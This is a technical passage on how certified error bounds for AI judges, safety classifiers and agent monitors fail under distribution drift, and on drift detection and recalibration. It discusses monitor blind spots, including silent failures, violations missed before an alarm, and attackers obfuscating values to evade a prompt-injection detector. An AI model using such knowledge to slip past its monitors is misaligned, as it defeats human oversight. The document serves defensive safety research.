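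This applies to statistical bounds. A region bound survives any drift inside the declared set, provided the right verdicts stay the same.

### How much the error can rise

If the drift is small enough, a developer can still limit the error. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the probabilities of a pair $z$, an input together with its right verdict, in calibration and in deployment. For any loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, the increase in expected loss is

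$$\sum_z \ell(z)\,\big(q(z)-p(z)\big) \;\le \sum_{z:\,q(z)>p(z)} \big(q(z)-p(z)\big) \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality leaves out the pairs that became rarer, because they can only lower the sum, and replaces $\ell$ with its maximum of 1. The result is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If this distance is 5%, an evaluator with a 1% bound has an error of at most 6% after the drift.

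If the original bound holds with 95% confidence, so does the new limit. A bound on expected error gives a weaker guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the new limit then also holds only on average over calibration sets, so the error at an individual threshold can exceed it.

In the worst case, drift can raise the error all the way to the limit. Suppose messages that the classifier always mislabels replace 5% of the traffic, all of which it had labeled correctly. Its error then rises from 1% to exactly 6%. The distance alone cannot give a tighter limit, because the total variation distance equals the largest possible change in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 (*Beyond Rational Illusion*, 2026).

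Drift increases tight bounds the most in relative terms. With a distance of 5%, a 0.1% bound becomes a 5.1% limit, 51 times what the developer advertised. Lowering the evaluator's original bound from 1% to 0.1% reduces the limit after drift only from 6% to 5.1%.

The calculation also assumes that all the calibration examples come from one distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover the case where each example comes from a different distribution, and their limit adds up the distances between every calibration example and the deployment example. For 500 examples at a distance of 5% each, the sum is 2,500%, which makes the limit useless.

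A limit on ratios can be much tighter. If no pair becomes more than $\Lambda$ times as common, then $q(z) \le \Lambda\,p(z)$ for every $z$, and

$$\sum_z \ell(z)\,q(z) \;\le\; \Lambda \sum_z \ell(z)\,p(z) \;\le\; \Lambda\alpha .$$

With $\Lambda = 3$, a 1% bound becomes 3% and a 0.1% bound becomes 0.3%. Drift can reach this limit if every case the evaluator gets wrong becomes three times as common. Its errors then grow from 1% to 3% of traffic, and the cases it gets right shrink from 99% to 97%.

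However, anything entirely new makes $\Lambda$ infinite. If 1% of messages contain a slang word that didn't exist during calibration, the ratio limit no longer constrains the error, while the total variation limit may rise by only one percentage point. A developer can combine the two limits. If a share $q$ of the traffic is new and no pair in the rest is more than $\Lambda$ times as common as in calibration, the error is at most $(1-q)\Lambda\alpha + q$. With 2% new traffic, $\Lambda = 2$ and a 1% bound, the error is at most 3.96%.

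The largest ratio often overstates the danger, because only the cases the evaluator gets wrong matter. At worst, an evaluator with a 1% error rate errs on the 1% of calibration cases whose frequency has grown most, so $\Lambda$ can be replaced by the average ratio over those cases. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses a similar average to study a method that corrects for known ratios. In one example, the quantity that governs the method's uncertainty is a quarter of what the largest ratio would suggest.

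### Why the size of the drift is usually unknown

Both limits concern inputs paired with their right verdicts, so comparing inputs alone can't detect a change in the right verdicts. If a new policy reverses the right verdict for 3% of messages, comparing inputs would give a distance of zero and a $\Lambda$ of 1, but the true distance is 3% and $\Lambda$ is infinite.

Even for inputs alone, showing that a distance is large is much easier than showing that it is small. If the share of messages containing slang rises from 2% to 12%, the distance is at least 10 percentage points. It could be far more, since a feature nobody measured may have changed by 40 points. The error limit requires an upper limit on the distance, which no number of such comparisons can provide.

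*C-RAG* (2024) derived a limit of this general kind for language models that look up documents before answering. The limit uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 28%. The researchers could calculate the distance because they created the drift themselves by reweighting test examples, but a company whose customers have changed can't calculate it.

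Ratios are no easier to estimate. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), unconstrained methods overestimate the ratio when deployment contains many inputs of a kind that was rare or absent in calibration. A developer could instead assume a range for the ratio, but would need a reason to believe the range is right. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) shows that a guarantee built on such a range holds in full if the true ratio is always inside it. Otherwise the guarantee weakens, though only slightly if the true ratio is inside the range most of the time.

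An estimated distance may also be a poor guide to the error. Rahman and colleagues suggest estimating the distance from new scores and recalibrating when it grows too large. They tested this by gradually adding noise to the detector that checks AI agents' tool calls. The correlation between the measured distance and the rate of violations in target fields, such as an email's recipient, was only 0.19 with a single fixed threshold and 0.10 with a fixed threshold for each type of field. The per-type thresholds exceeded their 2% limit once the distance passed about 41%, where the total variation limit would have allowed an error of 43%.

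### A change in proportions

Drift can break a bound without any new kind of input. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.2% of ordinary messages and 5% of messages about medicine. If 90% of messages are ordinary, its average error is

$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.68\%,$$

which is within a certified limit of 1%. If medical messages grow to 40% of the traffic, the average becomes $0.6 \times 0.2\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 2.12\%$, more than twice the limit. Every message would still pass a gate that admits both kinds.

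The average error rises above 1% once medical messages exceed one-sixth of the traffic. If their share falls to 5% instead, the error drops to 0.44%, but the guarantee no longer applies in that case either.

The shares moved by 30 percentage points, so the total variation limit is 31%. No message became more than four times as common, so the ratio limit is 4%, much closer to the true 2.12%. A developer who knows the error in each group needs neither limit and can also see that no mixture of the two groups would raise the average above 5%.

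### Tests on new data

A test result above the limit doesn't prove that drift occurred. For a bound on expected error, *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives two other possible explanations: the calibration set or the test set may have been unrepresentative by chance.

Gao allowed for both kinds of luck in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Activation probes predicted whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out an instruction hidden in a tool result, using the agent's activations just after it received the result. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and a case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggered an alarm. Gao set the threshold on 100 cases, which gave a 95% confidence upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate, within the 10% target. On 75 cases built from different user tasks, the main probe raised false alarms in 14, or 18.7%.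 A monitor that combined the probe with information from the text raised them in 20.0%.

Without drift, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. Gao tested 20 combinations of monitor, dataset and limit, which makes one such result more likely, but a Bonferroni correction for all 20 raises the figure only to 3.5%. The agent's model, the probe and the threshold were all fixed, so a change of tasks was enough to invalidate the bound. Gao formally classed the test as insufficient because it had 38 cases with unsafe attempts instead of the planned 40, but that shortfall affects the detection results more than the false alarms.

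The same probe's threshold for a 5% limit produced no false alarms on those 75 cases. Drift can thus violate one bound but not another, depending on which scores change. In Gao's tests on high-stakes messages and refusals, thresholds for a 10% limit produced false-alarm rates of 2.0% and 8.7%. Gao warns that a measured rate within the limit doesn't by itself certify that the bound carries over to deployment.

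In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested intervals on a different dataset from the one used to calibrate them. Their judge models rate summaries from 1 to 5, and a conformal method turns each rating into an interval that should contain the average human rating 90% of the time. They calibrated the intervals on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and tested them on DialSumm, a set of dialogue summaries, and then did the reverse. With three judges and four qualities to rate in each direction, this gave 24 settings.

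Only one of the 24 reached 90%. The researchers then rounded the ends of the intervals to ratings that people could have given, which raised the number to six. The table shows how many human ratings of dialogue summaries fell inside the intervals when GPT-4o mini was the judge. Its first column of results is for the conformal method the researchers considered the best balanced.

| Quality | Calibrated on dialogue summaries | Calibrated on news summaries | Calibrated on news summaries, then rounded |
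|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 90.1% | 18.5% | 31.3% |
| Fluency | 89.6% | 79.1% | 86.5% |
| Relevance | 90.1% | 84.8% | 91.6% |
| Coherence | 90.2% | 86.1% | 89.6% |

The intervals for consistency were far too narrow. They averaged 0.54 points wide when calibrated on news summaries, compared with 1.84 points when calibrated on dialogue summaries. Sheng and colleagues found that coverage after the swap was often higher when the calibration ratings were not too skewed towards a few values.

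Under the total variation limit, a rise in the miss rate also sets a minimum on the distance between two datasets. GPT-4o mini's consistency intervals missed about 9% of human ratings on news summaries and 81.5% on dialogue summaries, so the distance between those datasets must be at least about 72 percentage points. This drift is severe, though part of it may come from how people used the rating scale rather than from the summaries themselves.

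### Thresholds that adapt

Kotte studied whether thresholds can adjust automatically to drift. Language models extracted names from text or answered questions, and abstained when their confidence was below a threshold. Kotte set the thresholds on one dataset, with a target of at most 10% errors, and then used them on another. The data changed from news to social media, from news to Wikipedia, or from trivia questions to Google queries. With up to six models, this gave 16 transfers. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of them, and in the other two the models answered almost nothing.

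These transfers are weaker evidence about drift than the count suggests. On the new datasets, the models would have been wrong 40% to 84% of the time if they had answered every case. By Kotte's minimum for abstention, they had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of cases to meet the target. The thresholds probably had no valid bound even before the transfer, because in Kotte's main results none of the 121 settings for name extraction and question answering received a certificate at the 10% limit, even without a change of dataset.

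Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold after every case, using feedback on whether the answer was right. Kotte tried seven step sizes, and every one missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. However, the published rule appears to move the threshold in the wrong direction. It is

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size and $e_t$ is the error on case $t$, or 0 if the model abstains. The model answers when its confidence is at least $\lambda_t$. A wrong answer therefore lowers the threshold, which makes the model answer more often. The results fit this reading. In half of the transfers, the model abstained on 10% of cases or fewer, although 43% to 73% of its answers were wrong, and larger steps led to less abstention. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general.

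Even a corrected rule would still count abstentions as cases without errors. If it kept errors at 10% of all cases while the model answered only half the cases, 20% of the answers would be wrong.

Kotte also tested a monitor with full feedback, which receives the right answer to every case, including those on which the model abstained. For each possible threshold, the monitor keeps a running upper limit on the error, and it lets the model answer only where that limit is within the target. With a 10% target, it certified none of the 16 transfers and abstained on everything, so it never exceeded the target. With a 40% target, it certified some answers in one transfer from news to social media, where it answered 56% of cases and stayed within the target.

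Results were better under gradual drift. Kotte set thresholds on the first 60% of a dataset and tested them on the rest, with news articles, for example, ordered by publication date. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 settings, while adaptive ones missed it in only 1. In another test, Kotte made high-risk examples up to three times as common. The share of settings in which fixed thresholds missed the target rose from 8% to 56%, while the share for adaptive ones stayed below 12%. These rates don't show how many cases the models answered. The published rule keeps raising the threshold when errors are rare, so a model could avoid missing the target by no longer answering.

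### Why the failure is silent

An evaluator's log contains only its own verdicts, not the correct ones, so its error rate can rise without any change in the log. In the two-group example, the classifier could miss three times as many threats after the drift while still flagging the same share of messages.

Confidence scores don't reliably reveal the problem either. In Kotte's measurements, the models' average confidence was nearly the same on the trivia questions (80.9%) and the Google queries (80.6%), but their error rate was 44% on the trivia questions and 80% on the Google queries.

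The labels that do arrive can be unrepresentative. False alarms produce more feedback than missed detections, because a user whose harmless message is blocked may complain, but the sender of a threat that gets through has no reason to report it. A company that checks only the answers its model gives also learns nothing about the cases on which the model abstained, so it can't tell whether answering more of them would be safe.

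Kotte proves that under arbitrary drift, a procedure that gets feedback only on the answers it gives cannot guarantee that their error rate always stays within the limit, unless it never answers. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer wrong, so the error rate is immediately 100%. Kotte concludes that full feedback is necessary, but the same adversary would defeat a monitor with full feedback, which also has to let the model answer before learning whether the answer is right. The more modest advantage of full feedback is that the monitor can measure the error in a group of cases before the model starts answering them.

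### Staying within the limit without a valid bound

The error rate can also stay low when the guarantee no longer applies. In a further test, Rahman and colleagues tried their separate thresholds for each type of field on unfamiliar tools. AgentDojo has four sets of tools, for banking, office work, Slack and travel. The researchers held out each set in turn and set the thresholds on the other three. They did this with six models, which gave 24 conditions. The highest violation rate in target fields was 1.5%, below the 2% limit.

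Rahman and colleagues call this empirical compliance and reserve the word "certificate" for cases where calibration and test data are exchangeable. Compliance depended on cautious thresholds. On familiar data, they let violations through in only 0% to 0.2% of target fields, so the error could rise substantially without exceeding the 2% limit. They also changed or blocked 42% of harmless fields on the unfamiliar tools. Per-type thresholds set without the conformal rule met the limit in 19 of the 24 conditions, and two methods with a single threshold met it in 14 and 12.

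A different kind of drift was much more damaging. The detector looks for fields that resemble untrusted text, so the researchers simulated attackers who avoid leaving the value they want in readable form. One detector's ability to rank attacked fields above harmless ones fell from 0.76 to 0.39, where guessing scores 0.5. A single threshold set on the old attacks then let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case.

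## Can the bound be restored after drift?

To restore a bound, a developer has to detect that the inputs have changed and then derive a new bound for the current inputs. Mistakes accumulate until both steps are complete. Some kinds of drift can be detected without labels, but deriving a new bound requires either fresh labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

### Watching the scores

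The cheapest thing to monitor is the evaluator's own scores. A sliding-window test keeps the latest scores, for example the last 100, and compares them with a fixed set of reference scores. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$D=\max_x\big|\hat F_{\text{window}}(x)-\hat F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big| ,$$

where $\hat F(x)$ is the share of scores no higher than $x$. If 5% of the reference scores and 40% of the latest scores are above 0.5, $D$ is at least 0.35. The developer runs the test on streams without drift to see how large $D$ gets by chance, and sets the alarm threshold near the top of that range.

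Such a threshold limits false alarms only over streams about as long as the trial streams. Leong tried the test on four safety classifiers and found false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of drift-free streams of 500 prompts. If separate stretches of traffic were independent, even a 2.0% chance of a false alarm per 500 prompts would become a 33% chance of at least one over 10,000 prompts.

A betting test can limit the chance of a false alarm over all time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each score $s_t$ arrives, fixes the size $\lambda_t$ of a bet that the score will differ from the reference average $\mu_0$. The stake then changes to

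$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t\,(s_t-\mu_0)\big).$$

With $\mu_0=0.1$ and $\lambda_t=2$, a score of 0.9 multiplies the stake by 2.6, and a score of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. As long as the expected score stays at 0.1, the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%, the alarm goes off at a stake of 20. Four scores of 0.9 in a row would be enough to reach it.

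The guarantee requires the exact value of $\mu_0$. In Leong's simulations of 500-prompt streams, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the exact value, but between 1.0% and 4.5% when this average was estimated from 500 reference scores. The all-time guarantee also slowed detection somewhat. When both tests used the same reference scores, the betting test took 35.7 prompts on average to raise the alarm, compared with 27.5 for the sliding window.

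### What an alarm on scores means

Leong's main benchmark tested the sliding window on 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. The test succeeded on 86.8% of them, which required raising an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream with no change. All 800 streams eventually set off an alarm, so every failure was a false alarm. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but this varied widely. The delay averaged 94 prompts for Llama Guard 3 on prompts rewritten in Singlish and 24 for the fastest pairing of classifier and change.

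Ordinary variety in prompts can also trigger the test. On harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

These results concern changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. A conditional shift can also leave the scores unchanged and so set off no alarm.

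Some changes alter the mix of verdicts without changing confidence scores. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options in *SHIFT-JEV*. When they changed how often each option was correct, monitors based on confidence or on the model's internal representation detected at most 1% of the changes. A test that compared the model's last 50 choices with how often it usually chose each option detected 95% for a smaller model and 99% for a larger one, after about 36 inputs. Accuracy hadn't fallen in these cases, so here too an alarm was only a reason to investigate.

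### Mistakes before the alarm

The expected number of mistakes before an alarm is roughly the detection delay multiplied by the error rate after the drift. If a classifier misjudges 30% of the new inputs, a delay of 39.7 inputs allows about 12 mistakes. A 0.1% bound would have allowed an expected 0.04 mistakes over the same number of inputs.

That figure assumes all traffic changes at once. Leong also simulated partial changes and compared the sliding window with CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time. The last column again assumes a 30% error rate on the changed inputs.

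| Test | Share of traffic that changed | Inputs before the alarm | Changed inputs among them | Mistakes on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Sliding window | 20% | 365 | 73 | 22 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 37 | 11 |

The lower two rows show the smallest changes that each test detected in at least 80% of simulated streams, so the delays exclude some streams that never triggered an alarm. CUSUM also has an unresolved problem with mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but hardly changed in another run of nominally the same experiment.

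How quickly staff respond can matter far more than how quickly the test detects drift. At a million messages a day, a test that needs 40 messages to raise an alarm does so in under four seconds. If staff then take an hour to switch to the fallback, the evaluator judges about 42,000 more messages and, at a 30% error rate, gets about 12,500 of them wrong. The alarm should therefore trigger the fallback automatically, which makes a low false-alarm rate more valuable.

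### Tracking the error itself

If some right verdicts become known after the evaluator has given its own, a monitor can track the error directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the error before deployment and a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the error since then. The alarm goes off when

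$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the developer is willing to tolerate. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising an alarm while the increase stays within the tolerance is at most $\delta$. Harmless drift therefore rarely causes an alarm. Labels may arrive late or in batches, and the distribution may keep changing, provided the cases are independent.

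The smaller the rise in error, the longer the expected delay before a method of this kind detects it, according to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023). When drift is gradual, Podkopaev and Ramdas also monitor the average error since deployment, but a long record of low error can keep that average low after the error rises. Suppose the error was 1% over 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 10%. It takes another 1,250 labelled cases for the average to reach 2%. If staff label one message in a hundred, 125,000 messages go by in that time. One remedy they mention is to start a new test at every time point, so that some tests contain only recent cases.

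The monitor in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on ranks instead. Each labelled case gets a strangeness score, such as the gap between the prediction and the right answer, and the monitor ranks it among the earlier scores. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely and no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever growing 20-fold, so growth that large is evidence of a change.

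The plain version of this test also reacts to harmless changes, so Prinster and colleagues give more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new inputs. In their example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, reweighting accounts for the change and the stake stays low. The alarm goes off if patients become much older than any in the training data, because reweighting then fails, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill. A second bet that uses only the patients' ages can tell these two cases apart, because ages change when the patients are older but not when the microbe appears, which is a conditional shift.

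| Monitor | Needs labels | What an alarm indicates | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | No | The scores have changed | Only over streams like the trial ones |
| Betting on scores | No | The average score has changed | Over all time, if the reference average is exact |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes | The error has risen by more than the tolerance | Over all time |
| Prinster and colleagues | Yes | Reweighting can't explain the change | Over all time, if the weights are right |

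Prinster and colleagues argue that betting on ranks tends to detect harmful changes faster than tracking the error. But a developer with a 1% limit needs to know whether the error is above 1%. Of these four monitors, only the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas can test for that directly.

### Reweighting old labels

Once the developer knows that the inputs have changed, the cheapest repair is to reuse the old labels. Under covariate shift, the old labels still hold, and the examples merely occur in the wrong proportions. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the old and new input distributions and $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, then

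$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

The left side is the average loss on the new traffic, and the right side is a weighted average of the loss on the old traffic. In the earlier example, a classifier errs on 0.2% of ordinary messages and 5% of medical ones, and the medical share rises from 10% to 40%. Ordinary messages get a weight of $0.6/0.9$, or two-thirds, and medical ones get a weight of $0.4/0.1$, or 4. The weighted average is 2.12%, which is the error rate on the new traffic.

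Uneven weights make a sample less informative. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, is a common measure of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative. With these weights, 900 ordinary and 100 medical examples have an effective sample size of 500, half the real number, so a high-confidence bound from the reweighted examples is correspondingly looser.

The identity also requires overlap between old and new inputs, because weighting cannot make up for a language or topic with no labelled examples.

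In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, usually by training a small model to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of both, an input to which this model assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of $0.8/0.2$, or 4. Leong tried this on the internal representations of the four safety classifiers, and for three of them the small model separated old from new perfectly. Every old example then got the minimum allowed weight of 0.1, and because the weights were all equal, the reweighting had no effect. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which could be mistaken for a sign that the reweighting had worked.

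The reweighting collapsed partly because the representations had so many dimensions. Leong randomly split one classifier's unchanged data into pretend "old" and "new" groups of 300 and 200 examples. With 768 numbers per prompt, the small model still labelled 94% of its training examples correctly as old or new, but it did little better than chance on other examples. Reducing each representation to 32 numbers restored the reweighting for two of the collapsed classifiers. On jailbreak prompts, the share of prediction sets containing the right verdict rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, bringing both close to the 90% target.

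These gains do not restore the bound. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the change was not limited to the inputs. Leong also didn't measure how often the sets contained both verdicts. Such a set amounts to an abstention, and a judge can reach any target by abstaining more often.

Afrin and Shihab found the same collapse in judge models that move between tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. They scored the judges' stated probabilities by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 or 0). In an artificial test with plenty of overlap, estimated weights improved the score from 0.324 to 0.256, and exact weights did no better. Between real tasks, weighting left the score at 0.362 because the wording of the questions had almost no overlap.

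### Changed group proportions

Weights are much easier to estimate when the traffic divides into a few known groups, because the developer only has to count the questions in each group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old questions were about programming, and 400 of 1,000 new ones are. The best estimate of the weight for programming questions is 4, but both shares are uncertain. Shihab and Afrin compute an exact binomial interval for each group's share of the old and new traffic. With two groups and at most a 2% chance that any of the intervals is wrong, the weight for programming could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 5.9.

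Their method, CS-WCP, includes a verdict in the prediction set if any combination of weights in these ranges would include it. This doesn't require trying every combination. The condition is linear in the weights, so software can take the upper or lower end of each range, whichever favours the verdict. The resulting set contains the right verdict with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-\delta_w-\tau_A-\kappa .$$

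In the bound given earlier, $\tau_A$ is the total variation distance between the new inputs and the old inputs after reweighting by group, and $\kappa$ is the average distance between the old and new distributions of the right verdict for an input. With $\alpha=10\%$, $\delta_w=2\%$ for the intervals and an assumed 3% for each of the other two terms, the guarantee falls from 90% to 82%.

Shihab and Afrin tested the method on 336 moves between real tasks, with eight judges and a 90% target. Ordinary conformal sets contained the right verdict in 88.2% of cases on average, and CS-WCP sets in 96.2%. Ordinary sets fell short of 90% on 128 moves, and CS-WCP sets on 48.

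CS-WCP reduced errors almost entirely by making the judge abstain more often. With two possible verdicts, the average set grew from 1.61 to 1.87 verdicts. If no set was empty, the judge gave a single verdict in only 13% of cases, down from 39%, and every error must fall among those single verdicts. On these averages, about 30% of the single verdicts were wrong with the ordinary method ($11.8/39$) and about 29% with CS-WCP ($3.8/13$), so someone who acts on them gains very little.

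A simpler method that treats the estimated proportions as exact did about as well. With a slightly stricter setting, its sets contained the right verdict in 97.0% of cases and had an average size of 1.89. CS-WCP's advantage is that its conservatism follows from a stated confidence level, whereas the simpler method's stricter setting was one of several the researchers tried.

### Changed base rates

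A company might use a judge to estimate the share of a new chatbot's answers that are correct, rather than to check individual answers. If that share, the base rate, has changed since calibration, the judge's pass rate is an inaccurate estimate of it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with two numbers from a labelled set. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

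If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, the judge accepts $q_1\theta$ of all answers rightly and $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$ wrongly. The pass rate $p$ is the sum of the two, and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With a pass rate of 0.70, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the chatbot's estimated accuracy is $0.6/0.7$, or about 86%.

From the same numbers, the judge's new error rate is 18.6%, because it rejects 20% of the correct answers and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. On a calibration set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its error rate would have been 15%. But only 2% of the answers it accepts are now wrong, compared with 11% on that balanced set.

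Even with unlimited unlabelled answers, the estimate of $\theta$ can be imprecise. If the sensitivity is estimated from 100 correct answers and the specificity from 100 wrong ones, the 95% interval for $\theta$ runs from roughly 76% to 95%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the sensitivity estimate. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of answer most needs more labels.

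The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both datasets. If the new questions are harder and sensitivity has fallen to 0.7 unnoticed, the same pass rate of 0.70 would mean that every answer is correct. If specificity has fallen to 0.7 instead, it would mean that 80% are correct.

Results with judges suggest that this assumption often fails when the task changes. Afrin and Shihab tested a related method, which uses unlabelled scores to adjust a judge's probabilities for a new base rate. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed. When the change was from one real task to another, it made the probabilities worse than the judge's raw ones in 49% of cases. Such corrections are safer when a new chatbot answers the same questions in a similar style than when the task is new.

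### A few new labels

The alternatives to new labels all assume that something has stayed the same. Afrin and Shihab's audit measured how much a few new labels can help. It covered 1,176 transfers, each moving one judge from an old task to a new one. The developer fits a map that corrects the judge's stated probabilities, using either the old task or 16 labelled cases from the new one. The map does harm if it makes the Brier score on the new task worse than using no map.

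They compared two kinds of map. Temperature scaling adjusts one number to make all probabilities more or less extreme. Platt scaling adjusts two, so it can also shift them all up or down. The harm rates below come from the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight small open models as judges.

| Map | Harm rate, fitted on the old task | Harm rate, fitted on 16 new labels |
|---|---|---|
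| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

With new labels, the best method did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for Platt scaling fitted on the old task. Much of that difference comes from the choice of calibration map, since temperature scaling did harm in only 13% of transfers even without new labels. But new labels made a large difference for Platt scaling. The figures are uncertain because the same eight judges and eight tasks recur in different pairings. The 95% interval for the 9% figure runs from 0% to 24%.

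A low harm rate describes how often a procedure helped across many judges and tasks, but it does not certify a limit on the error of any one judge on any one task. Even sixteen independent cases without a mistake would only support an upper limit of 17% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. Afrin and Shihab also derived a formal test for bad maps, but it can only reject maps, not approve them. With 1,024 labels from each task, it rejected only 13% of the maps that should have failed.

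Better probabilities don't automatically give better decisions, either. Both kinds of map normally keep the cases in the same order, so they don't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. They can also make an old threshold unsuitable. When the audit applied Platt scaling fitted on other tasks and kept a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined loss from errors and abstentions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 per case.

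### Recertifying each regime

SHIFT-JEV, the system by Saeed and colleagues, treats each kind of traffic as a separate regime with its own threshold. When a labelled batch from a new regime arrives, the system may retrain the model, keeping the update only if accuracy on held-out cases improves significantly. It then certifies a new threshold by fixed-sequence testing on other labelled cases. If later inputs from that regime are exchangeable with those cases, the error rate on the inputs the system answers is at most 10%, with 90% confidence.

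With 160 labelled cases per regime, this step gave fragile results. On customer requests, the larger of two models answered 67% of inputs with a 3.5% error rate. On financial news, it answered only 22 of 300 test inputs and got 6 of them wrong. The smaller model exceeded the limit even on its original tasks, with an 11.6% error rate. A certificate at this level needs at least 22 answered cases without a mistake, so 160 cases leave little margin when the model is confident about only a few of them.

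Before the labels arrive, SHIFT-JEV switches to a stricter threshold whenever an alarm goes off. This usually helped, but it does not guarantee the bound. On a set of exam questions, the share of streams in which errors exceeded 10% fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the customer requests, however, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%. The stricter threshold cut the share of inputs answered from 14% to 5%, and the remaining answers were no safer.

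### Repair without a certificate

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a different approach, in which a safety classifier keeps deciding instead of abstaining. Small probes use the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that its verdict conflicts with the company's written policy. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. If the estimate shows that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

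The company also uses the same estimates to monitor drift without labels. After an alarm, it labels 300 fresh cases, refits the probes and tests them on another 300. It accepts the update if, compared with before the drift, the share of violations caught is at most 5 percentage points lower and the share of harmless items blocked is at most 5 points higher. Otherwise it labels more cases, for up to four rounds, and retrains the classifier if the update still fails.

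The researchers simulated 100 drift episodes by mixing harmful material from ten unfamiliar categories into the traffic of Llama Guard 3. The procedure restored the bound in 79 of them, using a median of 600 labels per episode. In a separate detection test, the share of new material rose steadily from 0% to 30% over 19,000 inputs. The monitor detected the change every time, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 inputs had arrived, including about 420 from the new category. Depending on the category, the classifier missed 10.5% to 40.9% of the new material, or roughly 45 to 170 violations before the alarm.

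"Repaired" is used loosely here. With 300 test cases, the measured share of violations caught has a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points, so a 5-point tolerance can't reliably distinguish a good update from a bad one. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more violations than the old probes, and the median change was 1.4 points. A developer who wanted an error bound would have to set aside another labelled sample and apply the binomial bound to the finished system.

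Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. After each one, the researchers added the new material to the reference traffic so that it would no longer set off alarms. In two of the five series of successive attacks they ran, the final attack set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody labelled cases to measure the harm from those two attacks.

### A fresh certificate

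A new bound with the same standing as the old one requires a new calibration. The developer freezes the evaluator, including any refitted probes or probability maps, and draws a random sample from current traffic. Cases that users complained about or that set off the alarm are useful for repairs, but they can't replace the random sample because they are not typical. The labels must follow the current policy, and the sample must exclude any case used in the repair.

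Recalibration requires as many labeled harmful messages as a first calibration, but the developer can tighten the limit on the miss rate as the labels come in. If the classifier hasn't missed any harmful messages, the developer can claim a 5% limit after 59 of them and a 1% limit after 299, with 95% confidence in both claims together. This works because the developer can make a false claim only after a run without misses that has at most a 5% chance of happening.

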